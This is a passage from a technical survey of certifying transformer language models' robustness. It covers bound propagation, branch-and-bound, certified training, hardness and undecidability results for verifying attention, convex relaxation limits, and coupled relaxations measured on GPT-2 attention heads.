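One version of BuFFeT picks one of the two planes for each product by a simple rule. The second adjusts all the weights by gradient descent until it proves the property or runs out of steps. At one layer, both do about as well as fixed planes. At six layers, the first certifies radii up to 1.8 times as large as fixed planes do, and the second up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the radii are up to 2.7 times as large. These are the best results across tasks, so they can't be compared with the average gains of Huang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues show the radii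 only in plots, so the table above has no column for six layers.

The optimization is slow. On SST, finding the largest radius with fixed planes takes 0.06 seconds at one layer and 11 seconds at six. With optimized weights, it takes 6 seconds at one layer and 16 minutes at six. The slowdown is roughly the same at every depth because each optimization step takes about as long as one ordinary pass. The method should therefore be feasible on somewhat deeper models.

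Liu and colleagues also combined their planes with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues on the three-layer SST model at a fixed radius. The certified lower bound on the margin improved by 0.5% with optimized planes, by 1.2% with the softmax bounds and by 1.6% with both. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, so the two methods seem to remove different errors. Both gains are small, which suggests that most of the looseness in that model comes from other sources, or that three layers are too few for the improvements to accumulate.

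Running time also depends on the direction in which the program propagates the bounds. CROWN works backwards, rewriting the bounds on a late layer in terms of earlier layers until only the input is left. In attention every position depends on every other, so this requires a matrix for every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues work forwards through the attention layers, expressing the bounds in terms of the word that changes, and backwards through the rest. In a test with models a quarter as wide, this combination took about 25 seconds and gave almost the same radii as working backwards throughout, which took 140 to 181 seconds. Working forwards throughout took about 13 seconds, but the radii were 17% to 42% smaller.

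### Splitting the problem into cases

*Branch-and-bound* splits the problem into cases, bounds each one separately, and splits the unproved cases again. In the small network at the start of this section, each ReLU has a positive and a negative case. If both sums are positive, $y$ is $2x_1$. If only one is positive, $y$ equals that sum, and if neither is, $y$ is 0. None of these can exceed 2, so checking the four cases lowers the linear bound of 3 to 2, the exact maximum.

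With $n$ ReLUs there can be $2^n$ cases. A feed-forward layer with 512 units applies 16,384 ReLUs to a 32-token sentence. Products and exponentials are harder still because no finite number of cases makes them linear, so the program can only cut their intervals into smaller pieces. Halving the intervals of both factors in a product gives four rectangles, each with a quarter of the original mean gap.

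Rezazadeh and Davoodi compared their verifier, which uses an exact softmax bound, with branch-and-bound on selected one-block models, allowing branch-and-bound 600 seconds per instance. With four tokens of width 16 and a perturbation of 0.05, branch-and-bound certified 50% of instances and the softmax bound 62.5%. With width 32 and a perturbation of 0.03, branch-and-bound certified 29% and the softmax bound 50%. Branch-and-bound took between 268 and 395 seconds on average, and the softmax bound took less than a tenth of a second. Branch-and-bound can in principle recover relations between scores that the softmax bound ignores, so it might certify more instances than the softmax bound if given more time, but it was already slow on these tiny networks.

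An annual international competition compares neural-network verifiers, and its sixth edition took place in 2025. None of the three 2026 papers reports results on the competition's benchmarks. Each uses models that its authors chose or trained, so it is hard to say which verifier is best. Exact solvers exist for transformers that replace the softmax with a simpler function called sparsemax, as in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, but are slower.

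### Training a network to suit its verifier

Simple bounds can become much tighter if training takes them into account. *Interval training* propagates a box around each training example, computes the worst loss that the box allows, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. For example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1. A network that computes $2x_1$ as $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)$ gets an interval of −4 to 4, while one that doubles $x_1$ directly gets −2 to 2. Both networks give the same outputs, so ordinary training doesn't favour either, but interval training favours the second.

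Jia and colleagues used interval training in 2019 to protect text classifiers against word substitutions. The starting box can cover the embeddings of a word and all its listed synonyms, so the certificate applies to real sentences. Shi and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that these classifiers were convolutional and recurrent networks. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) brings certified training to decoders. It covers text changes that a user specifies in a program, and rewrites attention as a recurrent computation to make the bounds more precise. As the title suggests, the construction is for a single layer.

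The interval radii in the table above come from models for which Shi and colleagues report no interval training. Interval training would probably increase those radii greatly, since it acts directly on the interval widths that grow from layer to layer. It also restricts what the network can learn, as the caps on matrix norms did in Newhouse and colleagues' experiments. It is unclear how much accuracy a language model with several layers would lose.

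### A ball around one word and 25 free tokens

These certificates allow smaller changes to the input than a proof of overwhelming does. They apply to classifiers that read a short text and choose between a few labels. One or two embeddings may move a short distance, or a word may change to a listed synonym. Overwhelming requires the next token, out of a vocabulary of 30,000, to stay the same whatever text fills 25 positions.

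The certified balls are small even for a single word. With three layers, the certified radius on Yelp is 7% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the label. Liu and colleagues suggest using their verifier on boxes around sets of related words, instead of balls, to cover more real words.

If only one word can change, a verifier is unnecessary for checking robustness to word replacement, because one can run the model on every replacement, as Shi and colleagues did for their comparison. A proof becomes necessary when several words change together, but the methods are weaker in that case. With two changed words, the average certified radius at three layers is 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083 on SST, about half as large as with one, even though the two-word test used shorter sentences. Huang and colleagues left out experiments with more than three changed words because the radii would have been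 too small for a useful comparison.

They argue that their method can nevertheless handle changes everywhere, since one changed word already affects every position from the second layer on. The procedure can do this, but the changes it tracks at the other positions start small. For free text, each free position would start with a set containing the whole vocabulary. If that set is ten times as wide as a certified ball, the error in each first-layer product of a query and a key can be a hundred times as large. Using a separate box for each possible token, as in the derivation for two layers, would avoid this in the first layer but not in the second. The method of Shi and colleagues is also fast partly because it assumes that few positions change.

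However, none of these experiments includes the long fixed string that makes overwhelming possible. In a 32-token review, one word can reasonably decide the label, and the enumeration found words that do. A prompt with hundreds of fixed tokens might give the free tokens a much smaller share of attention, and so make the second layer's intervals much narrower. Running one of these verifiers on a two-layer model with such a prompt would show whether linear bounds can preserve enough of that dilution to prove anything.

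## Is exact certification of attention computationally hard?

Bound-propagation verifiers are fast, but their bounds get looser with each layer. Complexity theory can partly settle whether any method could be both fast and exact, because its theorems apply to every possible algorithm.

Suppose we ask whether some input in a set changes a model's top token. If one does, that input is the evidence, and we can check it by running the model once. Problems whose yes-answers have short, quickly checkable evidence form the class *NP*. A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. A method is fast if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows at most like a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has such a method, a conjecture written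 P ≠ NP.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of feed-forward ReLU networks is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, every verifier for these networks is unsound, incomplete or slow on some of them. The result doesn't depend on attention, so a transformer's feed-forward layers alone can make exact certification hard.

A certificate has to show that no bad input exists, and there may be no short proof of that. In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) study whether any prompt up to a given length makes a model reveal a secret. For general models with deterministic output, they prove that certifying the absence of such a prompt is *co-NP-complete*, the counterpart of NP-complete for showing that no solution exists. Unless NP and co-NP are the same class, which few researchers believe, no proof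 system can give every safe model a short proof of safety that can be checked quickly.

### One head with a constant query

These theorems cover whole networks. Ataei, in a single-author preprint, asks the same question about a single attention head whose output is read along one direction. That reading could be the head's contribution to a rival token's lead, for example. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $h_j$ is its value along that direction, the output is

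$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} h_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

To find the largest possible output, pick a number $\lambda$ and ask whether $\varphi$ can exceed it. The denominator is positive, so $\varphi > \lambda$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) > 0 .$$

With a constant query, each term depends on only one token, so the program can maximize each term separately and add the results. This sum, $H(\lambda)$, decreases as $\lambda$ increases, and Ataei proves that it is zero exactly when $\lambda$ equals the worst-case value.

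Take a head that attends to two keys, each with two candidate tokens.

| Key and candidate | $e^{s}$ | Value | Term at $\lambda=2$ | Term at $\lambda=2.25$ | Term at $\lambda=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key 1, token A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Key 1, token B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Key 2, token C | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2.25 | −2.5 |
| Key 2, token D | 3 | 1 | −3 | −3.75 | −4.5 |
| $H(\lambda)$: best of key 1 plus best of key 2 | | | 1 | 0 | −1 |

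At $\lambda = 2$ the sum is positive, so some choice of tokens gives an output above 2. At $\lambda = 2.5$ the sum is negative, so no choice reaches 2.5. The sum is zero at $\lambda = 2.25$, which B and C attain: $(3\times3 + 1\times0)/4 = 2.25$. Token D has a higher value than C, but it would take attention away from B.

With 25 free positions and 30,000 tokens, each evaluation of $H$ needs 750,000 terms for the free positions, even though there are $10^{112}$ possible strings. Thirty bisections narrow the answer to a billionth of the starting interval. If the query also comes from a list, the program repeats the calculation for each candidate query. The method also works for continuous sets. If a key can be anywhere in a box, its possible pairs of score and value form a polygon, and if it can be anywhere in a ball, they form an ellipse. In both cases the best point is on the boundary and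 is easy to find. On GPT-2 small, the exact solution for a constant query took a median of 0.13 seconds per case.

This suggests an exact test for overwhelming in the simplest one-layer model. If the model has one head, standard layer normalization before attention but none at the end, and a feed-forward network that runs in parallel with attention, the query token's own contribution to the logits is constant. For each rival token, a single evaluation of $H$ then determines whether any free string of a given length can raise the rival's logit to match the predicted token's. Stambler and colleagues bound scores and values separately, so their algorithm can return "Inconclusive" in cases that this test would decide.

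The trick fails with two heads because their outputs are fractions with different denominators, and clearing both multiplies contributions from different tokens together. Feng and Stiller prove that exact certification is already co-NP-complete for two heads in one layer. Their proof encodes the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, and it may require exponentially small logit margins. They also show that a polynomial-time method exists if the margin isn't that small and the vocabulary and number of heads are fixed. When the number of heads may grow, the problem is hard even at larger margins. A verifier can still solve each head exactly and add the worst cases. The resulting bound is sound, but it is loose if no single string is the worst case for all heads.

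### When the query and a key both move

Ataei proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard when the query and one key vary in boxes, even if the head reads only these two tokens. The proof is short enough to check by hand. It encodes *maximum cut*, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups.

The key has one coordinate per node and the query has two per edge, all between −1 and 1. For each edge, the score multiplies one query coordinate by the difference between the key's coordinates at the edge's two ends, multiplies the other by the same difference with its sign reversed, and adds both products to the total. The score is linear in each coordinate, so it is enough to consider coordinates equal to −1 or 1. The sign of a node's key coordinate then gives the node's group. If both ends of an edge are in the same group, the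 difference is 0 and the edge adds nothing. If they are in different groups, the difference is 2 or −2, and the edge adds 4 when the query's coordinates have the best signs. After dividing by four times the number of edges, the largest score equals the largest fraction of edges that any division of the nodes into two groups can cut.

The query's score with itself is 0, so if the key has value 1 and the query has value 0, the head outputs $e^s/(e^s+1)$, which rises with the score $s$. In a triangle, at most two of the three edges can run between the groups, so the worst-case score is 2/3 and the worst-case output is 0.661. An exact verifier for such heads would solve maximum cut for every graph. The difficulty comes entirely from the product of query and key, because the values are constant and the softmax only converts the score into an output.

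Approximating the worst case is hard too. Ataei considers two-token heads like these whose score can range over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can bound the worst case of every such head to within 1/200 of the output's range. A bound that accurate would estimate the maximum cut to within a factor of 1.038, but Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can achieve a factor below 17/16 (1.0625).

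The theorem rules out only fast methods that guarantee an error below half a percent of the range. A fast method with an error of 1% could still exist, and it would be far better than the bounds on multilayer models so far. For the score itself, a known fast method overestimates the maximum in these examples by a factor of at most 1.783. Under the Unique Games Conjecture, which is unproved but widely used, no fast method can guarantee a factor below about 1.68. Errors of this size matter, but they don't explain bounds that are too loose by orders of magnitude.

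The difficulty also depends on the shape of the set. If the two tokens vary in balls around zero instead of boxes, and the values are constant, the worst case is easy to compute from the largest factor by which the query-key matrix can stretch a vector. Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is for balls when there are more keys or the values vary.

### From one layer to two

In the first layer of a decoder, the last position has a constant query and every free position holds a token from a known list, so each head on its own is an easy case in Ataei's map. In the second layer, the query depends on the free text. If the program encloses that layer's inputs in boxes, the query and the keys both vary in boxes, and each head is a hard case. The scores can also vary enough for the approximation result to matter. An interval of length 1.12 to 2 means that a score is uncertain by ±0.56 to ±1, and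 in Ataei's measurements on GPT-2, perturbing the tokens by 1% was typically enough to cause that much uncertainty.

This comparison is an inference from Ataei's theorems, which concern one head and one linear readout of its output. A whole model adds up many heads and passes the sum through further nonlinear steps. More importantly, the verifier chooses the boxes, and the hard cases might involve only vectors in those boxes that no text produces. The theorem about boxes would not apply to a method that tracked which vectors real strings can produce.

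Feng and Stiller close much of this gap by using token strings as inputs. They prove that certification is co-NP-complete for two layers that each attend to the whole text, even with one head per layer and a fixed vocabulary. The prompts follow a given template, the width grows only polynomially, and the logit margin does not have to be exponentially small. The hardness therefore can't come from artificial vectors in a box or from margins as small as rounding error.

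Depth alone doesn't make exact certification hard. Feng and Stiller also allow any number of earlier layers in which each position attends only to a short window of text, followed by a single head that attends to everything. If there is one earlier layer, in which each token attends to itself and its predecessor, each key depends on two tokens. The program can then list the pairs and keep overlapping pairs consistent as it moves along the text. Each further layer of the same kind adds a token to the window, which multiplies the list's length by the vocabulary size. For a fixed vocabulary, the running time is polynomial as long as the combined window grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. But if an earlier layer attends to the whole text, a key can depend on every token before it, and there is no short window to list.

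The easy case applies only when the method computes the weighted averages exactly, as fractions, and reads the prediction directly from the last head, without the feed-forward network and normalization that follow it in GPT-2.

### Texts of any length

When texts can be of any length, exact certification can be impossible. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study the problem of deciding whether a given encoder accepts any text. If accepting a text means producing a certain output, then certifying that the encoder never produces that output means showing that it accepts no text. They prove that the problem is *undecidable* for a class of encoders with exact arithmetic, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly for every encoder in the class, however long it runs.

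The proof uses tiles that must match their neighbours, arranged in a triangle of growing rows. A text lists the tiles row by row. Two layers of the encoder compute each tile's row and column, a third compares the tile with its neighbours, and a fourth collects the results. The encoder accepts a text exactly when the tiling is valid, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a valid tiling of some size exists. The construction uses *hardmax* attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring positions, and its position encodings contain the position number and a running sum.

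Sälzer and colleagues left the softmax case open. According to *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025), later work proved that verification is also undecidable for softmax attention if the precision is finite but unbounded. One plausible reason is that transformers can do arithmetic on the number of times each token occurs. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and Kozachinskiy, 2025) proves that they can test polynomial inequalities in these counts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. So if a program can turn any such equation into a transformer that tests it, no algorithm can decide whether such a transformer accepts at least one text.

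Undecidability doesn't affect models in use, which have fixed precision, or proofs of overwhelming, which have a length limit. With a limit of $n$ tokens, the question is NP-complete for Sälzer and colleagues' encoders if running time is measured against $n$ itself. If it is measured against the number of digits in $n$, the question is complete for NEXPTIME, a much larger class for which the known methods take at least exponential time. Fixed-width arithmetic also makes the question decidable without a length limit. For periodic position encodings, this is because an encoder that accepts any text at all must accept some text of at most exponential length. But the problem is still NEXPTIME-hard with arbitrary position encodings.

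### How far exact solvers have got

One approach to exact certification is to accept a long running time. Liao and colleagues tried this for a small transformer in *Are Transformers More Robust?*. They replaced softmax with *sparsemax*, which sets low attention weights to exactly zero and is piecewise linear, so binary variables can record which piece applies. As *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) points out, two products of unknowns remain, query times key and attention weight times value, so the solver must handle quadratic constraints as well as binary variables. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* removes the first product by replacing learned attention with a fixed program that uses the tokens to select positions, but this changes the model.

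Liao and colleagues' network reads ten time steps of driving data, with 14 measurements each, and predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane. The verified version has one layer, two heads of width 4, and layer normalization without division. Verification allows only the last time step to change, but the problem still has about 2,500 binary variables, 4,000 linear constraints and 700 quadratic ones. On five test inputs, the solver averaged 39 minutes, and some runs hit the one-hour limit. Better starting intervals and a search outwards from the original input cut the average to under four minutes and the longest run to eleven minutes. In a later test on 60 inputs, some still needed more than an hour.

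Exact certification takes a lot of computation, but it makes a negative result informative. When the input could change by a total of at most 0.01, the transformers' answers stayed the same on 69 of 100 samples, while those of feed-forward networks of similar size stayed the same on all 100. The other 31 samples show real weaknesses of the transformers, which an incomplete verifier couldn't have distinguished from false alarms.

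### What hardness leaves open about trained models

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases in an infinite family of problems, so it doesn't determine how long one particular network takes to verify. The *Reluplex* solver, for example, proved properties of networks in a family of 45 meant for use on board aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and treating each ReLU as on or off gives $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the solver first ignores the ReLUs' two-part shape and solves the linear part of the problem. The bounds it derives along the way often show that a ReLU can only be on, or only off, so the solver doesn't have to split most ReLUs into two cases.

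The transformers in these hardness proofs are artificial. One has a graph written into its query-key matrix, and another checks tilings. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* proves an even stronger hardness result for heads that each read a single position. Its proof needs transformers that encode very large counters, and the paper suggests looking for subclasses that cannot encode them. None of these proofs shows whether training produces such weights, but a model that can follow complicated instructions in its prompt may well contain some hard cases.

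A proof of overwhelming also doesn't need the exact worst case. If a long fixed string dilutes the influence of the free tokens enough at every layer, even a crude bound may be enough. Ataei's results for single heads also suggest that approximations can suffice. When one key's score stays far above the others, simple bounds are almost exact. When the scores can move only slightly, a convex relaxation comes close to the true worst case in polynomial time. The hard cases are in between, where several keys compete and the scores can move by about 1.

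## How much is lost by bounding one operation at a time, and can it be recovered?

The verifiers that handle several layers bound each operation separately and then combine the bounds. Choosing better lines and planes as bounds increases the certified radius, but it can't remove the loss from bounding operations separately. Removing that loss requires bounding several operations together, which takes far more computation.

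### The best convex bound for each ReLU

Take the small network from the discussion of bound propagation,

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),$$

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Each sum lies between −2 and 2. Over that range, the smallest convex set containing the graph of the ReLU is a triangle with corners at (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). If we treat the two ReLUs separately and allow only convex sets, we can't do better than to let each output be anywhere in its triangle. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ both sums are 1, and each triangle allows an output of up to 1.5. The bound is therefore 3, exactly what simple linear bounds gave. The true maximum is 2.

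Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that the best relaxation of this kind limits a family of verifiers, including CROWN, the zonotope methods and several methods that start from a dual problem. They call this limit the *convex relaxation barrier*.

To measure how much the barrier matters in practice, the experiments computed the best relaxation exactly. This requires two linear programs per neuron, one for its lowest value and one for its highest, and then more programs for the margins. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 nodes and took more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows the results for a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 units. Each number is the share of test images for which some small change to the pixels causes an error. The exact solver was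 limited to an hour per image, so it gives only a range in two rows.

| Training method and largest change per pixel | Exact solver | Best separate relaxation | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 0.02 | 10.2–13.5% | at most 26.4% | at most 35.1% |
| Training on adversarial examples, 0.1 | 16.3–34.4% | at most 61.6% | at most 71.3% |
| Training against the relaxation, 0.1 | 14.5% | at most 17.2% | at most 18.3% |

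In the first two rows, the best relaxation closes only part of the gap between the fast bounds and the true values. A second test, on ten digit images, compared the radius that the best relaxation could certify with the size of the smallest successful attack. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the attack was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius.

Salman and colleagues suggest three causes. The relaxation uses a separate interval for each neuron in a layer, which discards the relations between them. Every ReLU that could be either on or off adds some error. The errors also accumulate with depth, because a loose interval in an early layer enlarges the triangles that bound the ReLUs in later layers.

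A verifier can get past the barrier by relaxing slightly larger pieces of the network. In the small network, it can bound each ReLU together with the sum that feeds it. Both inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ is at most $1+x_2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ is at most $1-x_2$. Adding these bounds gives 2, the exact maximum. The triangle relaxations give a looser bound because they use only the value of each sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a tighter relaxation for single neurons and reports a fast algorithm that outperforms the best possible method subject to the barrier, without modelling interactions between neurons.

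### Three points on a line

Perhaps training could find networks for which separate bounds are exact. For interval propagation, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that this is impossible even for three data points. The points are −2, 0 and 2, and a classifier should give a negative output at the outer two and a positive one in the middle. The function $1-|x|$ does this, and it is right for every change smaller than 1. As a ReLU network it is

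$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

For $x$ between −0.6 and 0.6, the true outputs lie between 0.4 and 1. Interval propagation lets both ReLUs reach 0.6 at once and returns −0.2 to 1, so it can't prove that the output is positive.

Another network might do better, but none can do it at every radius below 1. Such a network would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would equal 0 at −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, interval propagation gives some smaller interval strictly between them an output range that includes that value. So some interval inside (−1, 1) gets an output range that contains 0, although the real outputs are all positive.

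The theorem covers ReLU networks of any depth and shape, but it applies only when proofs are required right up to the boundary. For any fixed radius below 1, an earlier approximation theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, though it may need more than one hidden layer. If the points are 2 apart with alternating labels, one hidden layer is enough to classify them robustly, but no such network has interval proofs of robustness at radius 0.5 around nine or more of them.

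Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) report in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that more precise relaxations help with functions of one variable. But they prove that for some convex, increasing, piecewise-linear functions of several variables, even the most precise relaxation of single neurons cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that expresses the function. So training can reduce the precision lost by bounding operations separately, but for some functions it can't eliminate it.

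### A sum of maxima instead of one joint maximum

Ataei derives a similar limit for smooth operations and products, which make up attention and layer normalization. The limit concerns the *remainder*, the part of a function left after subtracting its value and its linear approximation at the original input. Linear bounds can represent the linear part exactly, so the loss comes from the remainder.

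Suppose two numbers $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ describe the change to the input, which can be anywhere in a disc of radius $\rho$, and the remainder is

$$\Psi = \tfrac12\delta_1^2 + \tfrac12\delta_2^2 .$$

Its maximum is $\rho^2/2$. A method that bounds the two squares separately allows each to reach $\rho^2$, although no point in the disc makes both that large, so it returns $\rho^2$, twice the true maximum. If both squares had been of $\delta_1$, they would have reached their maximum at the same point, and bounding them separately would have given the exact answer.

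In general, let the remainder be $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top Q\,\delta$, where $Q$ adds up the curvatures of all the operations and every curvature is positive or zero. Then

$$\text{true maximum} = \tfrac12\rho^2\,\lambda_{\max}(Q), \qquad \text{separate bounds} \;\ge\; \tfrac12\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,Q .$$

The largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}(Q)$ is the curvature in the worst single direction. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so it counts the curvature in every direction. Ataei calls the trace divided by $\lambda_{\max}(Q)$ the effective rank. It is 1 if all the curvature is in one direction, and it can be as large as the number of directions.

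Choosing better slopes doesn't recover the loss. A straight line above a curve at both ends of an interval is, at the midpoint, at least as high as the average of the curve's two end values. The remainder is zero at the midpoint, so this height is all loss, and changing the slope doesn't reduce it. At the original input, every operation is at the midpoint of its interval, so the losses add up. The same argument applies to a product of two uncertain numbers, where the loss is the product of the half-widths of their intervals. For a single layer of operations, this is a theorem that covers any choice of slopes. For deeper networks, it holds to leading order, provided the slopes approach the true derivatives as the changes shrink.

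Layer normalization shows how large the factor can be. A verifier has to bound the variance, which is an average of $d$ squares. If the token can move a distance $\rho$ in any direction, the second-order part of the variance is at most $\rho^2/d$. Bounding each coordinate's square separately gives $(d-1)\rho^2/d$, which is $d-1$ times as large, or 767 times in GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$.

How much separate bounds overestimate the change in variance depends on how far the token moves. If a token with mean 0 and variance 1 moves by 1% of its length, its variance can rise by 0.0201, of which 0.02 comes from the linear part and 0.0001 from the squares. Separate bounds raise the squares' contribution to 0.0767, so the total becomes 0.097, nearly five times the true maximum. The total is only 38% too large when the token moves by 0.1% of its length, but about 37 times too large when it moves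 by 10%.

### Keeping the products

Ataei proposes a relaxation that bounds a whole attention head at once. As before, it bounds the head's output projected onto one direction.

To keep track of which weights and token changes occur together, the coupled method puts the number 1, all the token changes $u$ and all the attention weights $a$ into one long vector $v$, and forms the *moment matrix*

$$X = v\,v^\top .$$

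This matrix contains the product of every pair of entries in $v$. These products include each weight times each coordinate of each token's change, and each coordinate of the query's change times each coordinate of a key's change. The scores and the output involve only such products and the original numbers, so both are linear in the entries of $X$, and linear functions are easy to maximize.

A matrix that comes from a real input has rank one, and that condition isn't convex. The relaxation drops the rank condition and requires only that $X$ be *positive semidefinite*, meaning that $w^\top X w \ge 0$ for every vector $w$. This still prevents the entry for $u_1u_2$ from being large unless the entries for $u_1^2$ and $u_2^2$ are large too. In the disc example, the two squares become two diagonal entries whose sum can't exceed $\rho^2$, and the bound is exactly $\rho^2/2$.

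The softmax needs a separate step. Let $t_j$ be the logarithm of the weight $a_j$ on token $j$, so that $a_j = e^{t_j}$. It equals the token's score minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated scores. The points on and above the exponential curve form a convex set, so modern solvers can enforce the lower bound $a_j \ge e^{t_j}$ exactly, through a constraint called an *exponential cone*. The matching upper bound isn't convex, so the method replaces the curve there with its *secant*, the straight line between the curve's endpoints on the interval for $t_j$. The secant's error grows with the width of that interval. It is at most about 0.5% of the weight's upper limit for a width of 0.2, 8% for a width of 1, and 49% for a width of 5.24.

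Several further constraints keep the relaxation tight. The weights must add up to one, and each score must stay within bounds computed beforehand. A less obvious constraint is that the product of a weight's distance above its lower limit and its distance below its upper limit must be non-negative. When Ataei weakened this constraint on small artificial heads, most of the gain in accuracy for small changes disappeared.

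The last step is needed for soundness because a numerical solver returns only an approximate optimum. In a preliminary run, the solver's answer was lower than a value known to be attainable in 230 of the 60,154 problems. Ataei therefore computes a slightly larger bound that is valid even if the solver's solution is inaccurate. This bound includes a generous allowance for rounding errors, but the allowance isn't rigorously proved to be sufficient.

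### First-order and second-order gaps

As explained earlier, bounding scores and values separately can leave a *first-order* gap, meaning one proportional to the size $\rho$ of the change. A *second-order* gap is proportional to $\rho^2$, so halving the change halves the gap relative to the range of the head's outputs. To halve the gap itself, we have to shrink $\rho$ by a factor of 2 if the gap is first-order, but only by about 1.4 if it is second-order.

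Ataei proves that the coupled relaxation has a second-order gap and gives an example where the gap is no smaller. Much of the gap comes from the secant, but only some of the secant's error matters. Raising the weight on a token can increase the output only if the token's value is above the weighted average, so errors on tokens with values below the average are harmless.

A certificate that needs much less computation has a first-order gap. It uses the highest possible value for each token and shifts as much attention to the tokens with the highest values as the intervals for the attention weights allow. Given these values and intervals, it handles a million tokens in 1.4 seconds.

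### 144 heads of GPT-2 small

Ataei ran all of these methods on every head of GPT-2 small with five short prompts. In the comparison below, the query is the fifth token, so each head reads five tokens. Each token's vector may move in any direction by a given fraction of its length, and the query either stays fixed or moves as well. The entries are median gaps as a percentage of the output's true range. α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that optimizes the slopes of its lines.

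| Query | Change per token | CROWN | α-CROWN | Cheap first-order certificate | Coupled relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 17% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 1% | 11% | 9.0% | 19% | 2.2% |
| Fixed | 2% | 26% | 20% | 22% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 21% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 0.5% | 64% | 53% | 23% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 27% | 9.8% |

With a fixed query, CROWN and α-CROWN have gaps about 4 times as large as the coupled relaxation's at every radius. With a varying query, the factor grows from about 7 to 22 as the changes get larger. The coupled relaxation was tighter in all 5,760 cases and at least twice as tight in 96% of them. Between 20 and 500 rounds of slope optimization, α-CROWN's median ratio to the coupled bound changed by less than 0.1%.

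The gaps with a fixed query are exact because the true worst case can be computed. With a varying query, the gaps are measured against the worst input a search found, so the true gaps may be slightly smaller. The search is probably good, since it found the exact worst case every time when the query was fixed.

On single heads, CROWN's gap also shrinks roughly like $\rho^2$. In these measurements, bounding operations separately therefore widens the gap by a constant factor but doesn't change its order in $\rho$. This fits the sum-of-maxima result, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply because a head's output also has a linear part.

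The low-compute certificate does surprisingly well for larger changes. With a varying query and changes of 1%, its gap is about an eighth of CROWN's. It uses the fact that the output is a weighted average of the values, so its gap can't exceed their spread, whereas CROWN's linear bounds can go far outside that range. In a proof of overwhelming, the free tokens change by much more than 1%, so a verifier for that problem should probably include a bound of this kind.

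The experiment covers only tiny changes to the tokens. When every token can move by up to 0.2% of its length, the coupled certificate is within 10% of the output's range in every case. At 0.5%, it is within 10% in 88% of cases. In a larger set that includes heads reading up to 13 tokens, the share is 37% at 1% and 24% at 2%. The certificate is looser for larger changes mainly because GPT-2's attention scores are sensitive to them, which widens the intervals on which the secant is used.

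Splitting the score intervals into cases recovers some of the loss. On one prompt, with changes of 1% and up to 24 solver runs per head, the median gap fell from 8.7% to 2.0%. These runs take several minutes for one head reading five tokens, since a single run takes a median of 22 seconds when the query varies and 10 seconds when it is fixed. CROWN takes about 0.01 to 0.02 seconds, and α-CROWN takes less than a second.

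### From one block to the next

These certificates cover only the computation from one head's normalized input tokens to its output, so they leave out layer normalization, the feed-forward network and all other blocks. Ataei lists certifying multiple layers as future work.

One experiment, by Ataei, measures what separate bounds lose across a block. A single token's vector changes slightly at the input of one GPT-2 block, and a head in the next block reads the result. Ataei took the block's remainder in the direction to which that head is most sensitive, which is how much the block's curvature, as opposed to its linear part, can shift the head's output. The test covered 132 cases from four pairs of neighbouring blocks, with changes between 0.05% and 0.2% of the vector's length.

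The theory predicts that separate bounds are loose by a factor equal to the sum of the operations' individual maxima divided by their joint maximum. Across the cases, the median predicted factor was 140, and the range was 33 to 722. Part of this factor is the effective rank, with a median of 11, which arises because different operations peak in different directions. The rest, a factor of about 14, arises because separate bounds don't let positive and negative contributions cancel, and because they assume that both factors in a product are largest for the same change, which is usually false.

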